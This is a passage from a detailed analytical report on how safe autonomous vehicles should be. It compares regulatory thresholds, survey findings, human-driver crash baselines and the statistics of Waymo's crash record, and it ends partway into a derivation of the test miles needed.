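A rule like GAMAB is difficult to apply because it requires choosing which existing system to compare autonomous vehicles with. Gavin's *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 paper from the US Department of Transportation, starts from such a rule, under which autonomous vehicles must be at least as safe overall as ordinary ones. In her 2016 figures, passenger cars had one police-reported crash per 200,000 miles and large trucks had one per 573,000. She suggests that trucks may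 do better because professionals drive them. A robotaxi company held to the standard of professional drivers might face a limit almost three times as strict as one held to that of private motorists, although trucks also drive on different roads.

The safety of the existing system also changes. The US road death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). A car that matched the 2024 rate would therefore fail a benchmark set at the 2025 rate, even if the car was as safe as before.

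Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases its limit on the death rate of the age group least likely to die, rather than on a transport record. That group is children between about 5 and 15, whose death rate is usually taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, on the assumption that people live with about 20 such systems at once. The resulting limit is 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

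Human driving fails this test even in Norway and Sweden, the safest countries in ETSC's comparison, which have 19 road deaths per million inhabitants. An autonomous fleet that replaced all Swedish traffic and drove as well as Swedes would pass GAMAB and fail MEM. However, a small fleet could pass MEM while driving much worse than humans. If autonomous vehicles covered 1 percent of the EU's traffic and killed people at ten times the present rate, they would cause about 4 deaths a year per million inhabitants. The result depends on the fraction of a twentieth and on averaging the risk over people who rarely encounter the vehicles. The starting figure is also out of date, since fewer than 2 in 10,000 children of that age now die each year in rich countries.

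The standard of the careful and competent driver is even harder to quantify. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe an attempt in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving. Researchers then look for the range of behaviour that the experts accept. So far they have a proof of concept for one skill, keeping distance from the car ahead on a motorway. Covering other situations and the driving cultures of different European countries would take far more work.

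### From a benchmark to a validation target

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through every step from benchmark to test, using an example from ISO 21448. The example concerns automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, but engineers could use the same steps for a single hazard of an autonomous vehicle. The research received funding from Continental, a car supplier that would benefit from cheaper testing.

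The hazard is that the system brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it. The benchmark is the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. If people drive $M$ miles a year and have $A$ such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

The engineers may then add a safety factor $y$ greater than 1, which gives an acceptance criterion of

$$A_H = \frac{1}{yB}$$

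To get a validation target, they choose the probability $\alpha$ that a car which fails the criterion will pass the test by luck. If unwanted braking occurs at random and at a constant average rate, the car has to drive

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

miles without braking for no reason even once.

In an example with invented numbers, 1.5 million rear-end collisions in 3 trillion miles give a benchmark of one per 2 million miles. A safety factor of two makes the criterion one per 4 million miles. If $\alpha$ is 5 percent, the test target is about 12 million miles. The car fails if there is even one case of unwanted braking before then, and the engineers can't simply extend the test, because that would give a bad car extra chances to pass.

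The traffic data don't determine the safety factor or $\alpha$. Gavin, whose method uses a different formula, calls the choice of her equivalent figures "a subjective decision". In her table, at 95 percent confidence and with one failure allowed, a vehicle needs 425 tests to show 85 percent reliability and 6,851 to show 99 percent. She chooses 85 percent to represent human drivers and relates it to a finding that the driver was the critical reason for 94 percent of crashes. That finding is about what leads to crashes, not how often people crash, so the 85 percent figure has little to do with how safely people drive.

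The benchmark is too strict because it counts every case of unwanted braking as a collision, though often nobody is close behind. It is also too lenient, since emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. Without a safety factor, a system that prevented half of today's rear-end collisions could still pass while causing as many new ones as happen now.

Engineers can correct the strictness by estimating how often the braking does harm:

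$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C \mid E)\,P(E \mid HB)}$$

Here $R_{HB}$ is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The probabilities, from right to left, are that the braking happens when another car is in danger, that its driver can't avoid the collision, and that the collision is severe enough to count. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, one case in 100 leads to harm. The car may then brake for no reason once per 40,000 miles, and the test shrinks from 12 million miles to 120,000. The limit on harm is the same, so the test is a hundred times shorter only because of the three estimates. Betschinske and colleagues warn that such estimates can depend on the system, because when a system drives a car continuously, it influences the situations the car gets into.

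Their method requires engineers to repeat all this for every hazardous behaviour. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) by HORIBA MIRA, a British engineering company, lists hazards as varied as hard braking, door mechanisms, electric shock, fire and assaults on board, so a complete set of criteria could be long. There is no settled way to combine these criteria. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) advises manufacturers to combine the remaining risks from all scenarios into one figure and compare it with a threshold. But it warns that simply adding the risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the relevant cases are rare and unusual.

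### The European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

A footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests that manufacturers could consider limiting that overall figure to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. The footnote calls this limit "indicative" and bases it on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers set their own criteria and may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

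Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, so a comparison requires an average speed. At $v$ miles per hour, the limit is

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{v} \times 10^{8} = \frac{10}{v}$$

deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, including stops, this is 0.33. The US rate for 2025 was 1.10, which is 3.3 times as high. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, still about three times the European limit. The limit would equal that rate only for a vehicle averaging just under 10 miles per hour.

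The EU's death rate per inhabitant gives a rough check. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 43 deaths per million people would require an implausibly high 430 hours of vehicle operation per inhabitant a year, or 71 minutes a day. If the true figure is half an hour a day, the current rate is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour, or 0.8 per 100 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Even the best national records are not far below the limit. Global NCAP's *Global Road Deaths Falling But Most Countries Off Track*, summarising a report by the International Transport Forum, mentions only three countries with fewer than three deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, which is 0.48 per 100 million miles.

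To meet the footnote's limit, a vehicle would probably have to be two or three times safer than average European driving, although the limit is supposed to reflect current accident data. Rounding to the nearest power of ten could explain the gap. The JRC points out that the limit doesn't account for how well careful, competent drivers and the latest technology perform, which manufacturers are to consider under the regulation where data exist. A manufacturer could therefore meet the limit and still need to make its vehicles safer.

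A limit on deaths per hour also favours slow vehicles. Under the same limit, a shuttle averaging 10 miles per hour would be allowed one death per 100 million miles, while a car averaging 60 would be allowed only 0.17, so a passenger making the same journey could face six times the risk in the shuttle. Waiting in traffic also makes the limit easier to meet, because it adds hours with little danger.

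The limit would be hard to enforce on the fleets that the EU now permits. Under its small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would operate for 5.5 million hours a year and, at the limit, would cause about one death every two years. So several years without a death would be only weak evidence that the fleet was within the limit.

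The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and left the footnote unchanged. The new rules require systems that park cars at no more than 30 kilometres per hour to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in the car's path. Legislators can require this of a car slow enough to stop almost at once, but on ordinary roads a vehicle can't always avoid a crash.

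### How safe people want the vehicles to be

The JRC allows manufacturers to take into account that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to measure how much less in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles*, which surveyed 499 people. CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018) places the survey in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Each respondent rated various levels of traffic risk for either human-driven or self-driving cars, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The risks were expressed as deaths per kilometre or per head of population.

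The researchers inferred how many times safer a self-driving car should be from the risks people accepted, rather than asking them directly. For each type of car, they fitted a curve relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency. They then compared the risks that the same share would accept. For example, if 60 percent accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 from human drivers and 1 in 45,000 from self-driving cars, self-driving cars would need to be 4.5 times as safe.

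Survey respondents would tolerate the risk of self-driving cars only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. The gap between these two levels resembles the one between ALARP's two limits, and a regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between them.

Even the lower factor can't give an acceptable death rate without a baseline. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies it to the global rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people to get an acceptable rate of about three to five. Europe's rate with human drivers is already 4.3. If Europeans want autonomous vehicles to be four to five times safer than that, the acceptable rate is about one.

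In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough*, Liu called the results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. He wanted to repeat it with more people in other countries. Few respondents could have ridden in a driverless car at the time, and people may behave differently once robotaxis are cheap and easy to get.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied the psychology behind such demands in three experiments with more than 4,500 participants, published in 2021. They found that people distrusted algorithms and believed that they drove better than average, and that both tendencies raised the level of safety they wanted before they would use an autonomous vehicle. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, makes a similar argument. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks that people compare the machine with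 an idealised version of themselves, and that this double standard costs lives by slowing adoption. He contrasts the news coverage of Waymo cars that stopped during a power cut in San Francisco, injuring nobody, with the roughly 115 Americans who die on the road on an average day. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out at about 100.)

Some of this confidence may be justified. If 90 drivers in 100 have half the average risk and the other 10 have 5.5 times the average, then 90 percent are safer than average. A car that matched the average would double their risk. These drivers would also give up control, and they might reasonably doubt a company's estimate of its own car's safety. The surveys show that people want a safety margin, but the results can't separate prejudice against machines from these better reasons.

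### Slightly safer or a hundred times safer

Proposals for the safety margin over human drivers vary widely. According to *Acceptable Risk of Self-Driving Vehicles*, some lawmakers and regulators considered allowing vehicles that were as safe as human drivers or twice as safe, while other people, without much scientific basis, wanted them to be 2 to 100 times safer.

The best-known case for a low threshold is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves. They modelled road deaths if autonomous vehicles were allowed onto the roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and if they were held back until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting saved no lives in any scenario they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

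A much simpler model shows why. If $H$ is the number of people who would die each year with only human drivers, $s_t$ is the autonomous share of traffic in year $t$, and $r_t$ is the autonomous vehicles' risk relative to human drivers, the number of lives saved is

$$L = \sum_t H\,s_t\,(1-r_t)$$

In an example with invented values, human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year. Autonomous vehicles start 10 percent safer and improve by 10 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer in year nine. Once released, they gain five percentage points of traffic each year. Releasing them in year one would save 354,000 lives over 20 years, while waiting until year nine would save 140,000.

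Only 41,000 of the extra 214,000 lives are saved during the first eight years. The rest are saved later, when the vehicles are equally safe under both policies but early release has produced a larger fleet. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on adoption. If fear after early crashes limited the fleet's growth to two percentage points a year, early release would save about 142,000 lives, and its advantage would almost disappear. But the example assumes that the cars improve equally fast whether or not anyone uses them. If they need large fleets on the road to improve, waiting would lose more lives than the example shows.

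The model also assumes that somebody knows how safe the vehicles are. Koopman thinks nobody will know this before release, because deaths are too rare for a company to measure their rate in road tests. He argues that design teams should aim for a vehicle they expect to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Errors in the prediction and unexpectedly risky driving conditions might cut that margin by a factor of ten, which would leave the vehicle ten times safer in practice.

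He wants that remaining factor of ten for several reasons. Death rates for human driving vary with place, road type and the driver's experience. Customers overrate their own driving. News outlets report crashes by autonomous vehicles that they would ignore if a person had been driving. And courts may treat such a crash as a product defect, which could affect a whole fleet and cost the manufacturer far more than one driver's insurance would pay.

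Engineers in other fields commonly use a safety margin of two, for example by adding steel to double the strength of a beam. This doesn't work for software, because doubling the amount of code mostly doubles the number of defects. Koopman acknowledges this problem. A company can't simply build in a margin of 100, and any evidence that it has achieved one will depend on the same uncertain predictions that made the margin necessary.

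The two positions are closer than they look, because Kalra and Groves' threshold applies to how safe the vehicles actually are, while Koopman's factor of 100 applies to how safe their designers expect them to be. If a prediction could be wrong by a factor of ten, a company that wanted to be confident its vehicles were even 10 percent safer would need to predict that they were about 11 times safer. Someone can therefore accept the low threshold and still demand a large predicted margin.

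They do disagree about the second factor of ten. Bad publicity and lawsuits are good reasons for a company to build a safer car, but weaker reasons for a regulator to forbid one that would already save lives. They matter to the regulator mainly if a backlash would slow adoption enough to cancel the benefit, as in the example above. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. A small first fleet could limit the harm from a wrong prediction. If 1,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cause about 0.6 deaths a year at the US human rate and about 6 at ten times that rate. But it would take years to tell from deaths alone whether such a fleet was slightly safer than human drivers.

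The table shows the main proposals in the same unit, using the 2025 US rate as the baseline and a speed of 30 miles per hour to convert the European figure.

| Criterion | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| As safe as the US average | 1.10 |
| 10 percent safer (Kalra and Groves' low threshold) | 0.99 |
| EU footnote, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 0.33 |
| Four to five times as safe (Liu, Yang and Xu, tolerable risk) | 0.22 to 0.28 |
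| Ten times as safe (Koopman, in practice) | 0.11 |
| A hundred times as safe (Koopman, design estimate) | 0.011 |

Apart from the EU footnote, every row is a multiple of the human rate, so its value depends on which drivers are chosen for comparison. Vehicles 10 percent safer than the US average would still kill about twice as many people per mile as traffic in the three safest countries in the International Transport Forum's report.

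## Which human drivers to compare with

Human drivers in San Francisco have 2.4, 5.9, 8.1 or 65 crashes per million miles, depending on the study and method. The lowest figure comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. That study uses police records for the whole urban area, including Oakland. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found a rate of 5.9 for San Francisco County alone, and 8.1 after giving more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses the figure of 65, which is for ride-hail drivers whose cars carried sensors that also picked up minor bumps.

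An autonomous fleet with five crashes per million miles would appear to crash twice as often as the drivers in the IIHS study and one-thirteenth as often as the ride-hail drivers. All four rates may be right, because they cover different crashes on different streets. Waymo produced much of the research on which rate to use, including the study by Chen and colleagues, and a higher human crash rate makes its cars look better.

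### Crashes that nobody reports

Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact involving an autonomous vehicle. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes, sometimes to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a car park. A robotaxi company had to log this as a crash, but hardly any human drivers would report it to the police.

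The usual estimate of unreported crashes comes from a 2023 study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues. Waymo's safety page cites it as finding that 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police, though elsewhere the page gives the property-damage figure as 69.7 percent. Older NHTSA estimates were lower. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) cites them as showing that 15 percent of injury crashes were not reported to the police and another 9 percent were reported but not entered in the databases.

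If a share $u$ of crashes is missing from the records, researchers can correct the human rate like this:

$$\text{actual rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate}}{1-u}$$

The correction for under-reporting multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1.47 with the newer estimate and by 1.32 with the older one. For property damage, the multiplier is 2.5 or 3.3, depending on which of Waymo's two figures is right. Suppose an autonomous fleet has 1.2 injury crashes per million miles and police records show 1.5 for human drivers. The fleet looks 20 percent safer before the correction and 46 percent safer after it, using the newer estimate, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the correction. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from city to city and that a confidence interval for the national estimate is hard to calculate. Teoh and colleagues add that the method assumes human drivers'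 unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that autonomous vehicle companies report.

A simpler approach is to compare only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag opens or someone is seriously hurt. Such crashes are rare, however, so the comparison requires more miles of driving. Waymo does not correct for unreported airbag crashes, because nobody has estimated how many there are. Some measures that look objective are misleading. The *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a guide to these comparisons, warns against relying on whether a vehicle needed a tow truck. A robotaxi with a damaged sensor may need one after a minor collision that a human driver would drive away from.

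Insurance claims are another source. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) considers claims more consistently reported than other crash data, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has used them to assess Waymo. But liability claims concern harm for which the insured driver may be responsible, so they provide little information about crashes that other people caused. The insurers' baseline also groups drivers by where they keep their cars, not where they drive, and it combines freeways with city streets. The remaining option is to read the description of each autonomous vehicle crash and decide whether an ordinary driver would have reported it, as the IIHS researchers did.

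Even with complete records, a comparison can be misleading if the two crash rates use different units. If two cars collide after driving a million miles each, there has been one crash in two million miles, but each car has had one crash in one million miles. Robotaxi companies count crashes per vehicle. According to the RAVE checklist, counting vehicles in crashes gives a national rate 1.8 times as high as counting crashes, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the ordinary national crash count makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Of the 19 earlier baselines that Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues list, six have this problem.

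### Roads, districts and hours

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets (all roads except freeways) at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. Across the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A company that started driving on freeways but still compared itself with human drivers on surface streets could seem to improve without driving any better. Freeways also differ between cities, with 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix, according to Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues.

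Crash rates also vary within a city. Chen and colleagues deal with this by dividing the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculating a human crash rate for each. They then average these rates, weighting each cell by how far the autonomous vehicles drive in it:

$$B = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Here $m_s$ is the number of autonomous miles in cell $s$, $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate there, and $B$ is the adjusted baseline. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown. If they do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs, the city's average is 3.5. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, $B$ is 6.5. A robotaxi fleet with 4 crashes per million miles is therefore worse than the city average but much better than the adjusted baseline.

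Using 21.9 million of Waymo's driverless miles, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38 percent in San Francisco, 14 percent in Phoenix and 21 percent in Los Angeles. It raised the human rate for serious injuries by 47 percent in San Francisco but made no clear difference in Los Angeles. The data included too few deaths for a firm result in any of the three cities.

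The human baseline has to change as the cars start driving in different areas. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the right baseline was a crash rate below the city's average. It rose above the average as the cars moved into the busier north-east. Using the later baseline for the early miles would have exaggerated the cars' safety.

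The adjustment generally favours Waymo, but it is soundly reasoned, and other researchers can repeat it with public crash and traffic data. Its main weakness is that the cells are coarse, so a single cell can contain both a quiet lane and a dangerous junction. The public traffic data also leave out many local roads.

Robotaxis also drive at different times of day from other cars. In San Francisco, 40.5 percent of Waymo's driverless miles were between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent of human miles in 2016, the year for which Chen and colleagues had data. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7 percent and of crashes with airbag deployment by 16 percent. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for time and place together because of a lack of data on how far people drive at different hours, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain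 in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

Using a new source of traffic data, Waymo found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 6 times the average, depending on the city and the day. People do 1.5 percent of their driving in those hours, while Waymo's fleet does about four times that share. If the night-time rate is four times the average, this difference alone should raise the human baseline by about 14 percent.

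But matching the hours also changes which drivers are in the baseline. Driving at 2 a.m. is dangerous partly because more drivers are drunk or tired, so a fleet that operates at night is compared with a group that includes more of them. That comparison is reasonable if the fleet's passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but too generous to the fleet if they would have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

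The age of the cars matters too, because robotaxis are fairly new, while the human baseline includes many old cars without collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The RAVE checklist cites a 2017 study in which cars with both features ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as the same models without them. Some of the Swiss Re research therefore uses a separate baseline of recent models. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, treat this as a secondary comparison because most people don't yet drive such cars. But they expect such cars to make up most of the fleet eventually, so a robotaxi company that beats only today's average may have to meet a stricter baseline later.

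### Average, sober and professional drivers

An autonomous vehicle that crashes as often as the average driver is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober". He set out to estimate the crash rate of a "model" driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. His data came from an American study that recorded more than 3,500 people as they drove over three years. Model driving accounted for 12.3 percent of the crashes and, by his calculation, 18.7 percent of the driving. Its crash rate relative to the average is therefore

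$$\frac{0.123}{0.187} \approx 0.66$$

or about a third lower. In absolute terms, the rate falls from 20.2 to 13.5 crashes per million miles, including bumps that did no damage.

Nearly all of the reduction comes from leaving out distracted driving, which lowers the average crash rate by 33 percent. Leaving out drunk driving lowers it by only 0.5 percent. These proportions don't hold for deaths, in which alcohol plays a much larger part.

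The estimate is rough because it depends on only about 111 crashes during model driving. In Goodall's results, people with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as the model driver. It seems unlikely that a child makes someone drive twice as well as a person who is already sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Parents probably also drive their children on safer roads and at safer times. Such circumstances could explain part of the model driver's advantage too.

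Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. The ride-hail figure comes from a study of 5.6 million miles by the University of Michigan and others, presented in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, took part in the research and used the result to judge its own cars. The ride-hail drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. This doesn't show that they drove worse than private motorists, because the figures for private motorists come from police records, which leave out most minor collisions. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, who work for a competitor, object that the study gives too little detail about damage and injuries for anyone to match its crashes with those of autonomous vehicles.

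Jäger and colleagues used this baseline but counted only crashes for which the driver was mainly responsible. They read reports of 21 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and judged the car mainly responsible for five. They had no such reports for the ride-hail drivers, so they assumed that these drivers were responsible for half of their crashes. If the true share were about a quarter, as it was for Waymo's cars, the human baseline would be half as high.

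Waymo's engineers also use a computer model of an ideal driver who is never impaired and always watches the hazard, which no human manages all the time. The model simulates how this driver responds to a dangerous situation that has already begun, so engineers can use it to judge whether a crash was avoidable but not to calculate a crash rate per mile.

The right human driver to compare with depends on the question. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues distinguish between two questions: how a fleet compares with present-day driving, and whether it meets society's expectations of the technology. The average across all drivers, including drunk ones, is the right baseline for estimating how many crashes a fleet prevents if it replaces a cross-section of today's traffic. A sober, attentive driver is closer to the legal standard of care. A fleet could be safer than the average driver but less safe than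 a sober, attentive one, for example if it had 20 percent fewer crashes than average when the attentive driver would have 33 percent fewer.

### The RAVE checklist

With so many choices available, researchers could adjust a baseline until they got the answer they wanted. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is meant to make this harder. It came out of a meeting of experts in Washington in January 2024. Its 15 authors include people from universities, insurers and IIHS. Seven worked for companies developing autonomous vehicles, including four at Waymo.

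The checklist has 15 recommendations. Researchers should match the crashes and miles they compare, use the same units, report statistical uncertainty, and describe their data and methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should be cautious about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about deaths, because fatal crashes often have different causes. When they can't remove a bias, they should show how the result changes under different assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the autonomous vehicle look worse. For example, the checklist cites a Waymo study in which 48 percent of the company's crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, so leaving them out would cut the crash rate almost in half.

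Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe a data source or a method, so two studies can both follow the checklist and use very different baselines. The later paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommends that researchers publish the baseline and the planned comparisons before a fleet has driven many miles. Otherwise, as the data grow, a company has more comparisons from which to pick the flattering ones.

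The checklist also prompted work on an international standard. ISO registered the project, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, in January 2026, and it is now a working draft, an early stage in the process. The standard will recommend good practice for assessing fleets already on the road. Its scope excludes ethics, simulation, near misses and predictions made before deployment. It could therefore make comparisons with human drivers more consistent, but it is unlikely to specify how much safer than human drivers a fleet has to be.

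### The IIHS study

The IIHS study shows how much judgement goes into a single crash rate. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, such as those from Cruise and its owner, General Motors, which each reported the same crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, involved a human driving the car or weren't really crashes. They also excluded two with inadequate descriptions, which left 736.

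For each of these they asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the car. They always answered yes if an airbag had opened, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they counted the maybes too, so 159 incidents, or 22 percent, were possibly police-reportable.

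Waymo's vehicles were involved in 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those happened without a human driver in the car. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish adequate mileage data. Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

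| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result means little, because one fewer crash would have halved Waymo's rate there. The San Francisco result probably understates the difference, because Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human rate covers a much larger area with quieter roads. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35 percent below that human rate, but it would be 73 percent below the county rate of 5.86 from Chen and colleagues. This second comparison is rough, since the county figure covers only 2022.

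The overall human rate also weights each city by its human traffic. Weighting the four cities by Waymo's miles instead, using Chen and colleagues' method, lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the difference from 68 to 67 percent. So the mix of cities hardly matters here, although the choice of area within a city matters a great deal.

The result depends far more on how the researchers coded the incident descriptions. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 372 of the 736 incidents. If all 372 counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. If only the 25 definite cases counted, it would be 0.5, or 88 percent below the human rate. Neither extreme is a fair comparison, but the range shows that dividing the raw number of reports by miles and comparing the result with police statistics is unreliable.

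To check their coding, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the reports mentioned police involvement. Police were mentioned in 68 percent of the yes cases, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the noes. The researchers conclude that their coding was consistent and probably cautious. The order of the percentages supports consistency, but it is less certain that the coding was cautious. There were so many noes that 16 percent of them is about 92 incidents, slightly more than the total with police involvement among the other 159. Police may attend a minor bump because a robotaxi is blocking the road, so these 92 incidents don't show that the coding was wrong, but the figures don't clearly show that it was cautious.

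The human figures also have problems. In Phoenix, the recorded number of crashes barely changed from 2023 to 2024, but the official mileage fell by 18 percent, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55. The researchers suspect an error or a change in state reporting, though they found that it didn't affect their conclusions. They could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle, and they did not match speed limits. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Slower roads could lower Waymo's injury rate and make its driving look safer than it is. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for humans, which suggests that its cars did more of their driving at dangerous hours.

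Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than the human rate. Part of this difference is unrelated to driving skill, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to hurt. Only 19 percent of the crashes with an empty car involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 percent of those with passengers. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but accept that having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

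They also stress that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human rate includes crashes by impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. As a rough illustration, if Goodall's model driver had a third fewer police-reported crashes than average, the human rate would fall from 4.06 to 2.7, and Waymo's would still be 53 percent lower. For these miles, the finding that Waymo's cars crashed less often than people seems to hold regardless of which human drivers are used for comparison. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the finding does not extend to other companies.

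The researchers call their method "unsustainable". Three people had to read hundreds of descriptions, many vague or partly blacked out, and another study that used six more months of data had nearly 50 percent more incidents. When the IIHS study appeared in July 2026, its 50 million miles were less than a fifth of the driverless miles Waymo had reported. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash and use the same injury categories as the police, so that researchers could download the data and immediately calculate a rate.

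## How many miles a statistical demonstration takes

Traffic in the United States causes about one death per 90 million miles. Driving 10 million miles without a death therefore shows very little about a fleet's safety, since average human drivers would do the same about nine times out of ten. *Driving to safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016), gives the best-known calculation of how far a fleet would have to drive before its record became convincing. It uses the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the 2025 rate.

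### A record without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone during the test. Let $R$ be the highest acceptable death rate per mile. A vehicle with exactly that rate has a chance of $1-R$ of getting through any given mile without a death. If the miles are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ of them is $(1-R)^n$. This is the chance that it passes the test by luck. The confidence level $C$ is one minus that chance, so

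$$1 - C = (1-R)^n$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-R)}$$

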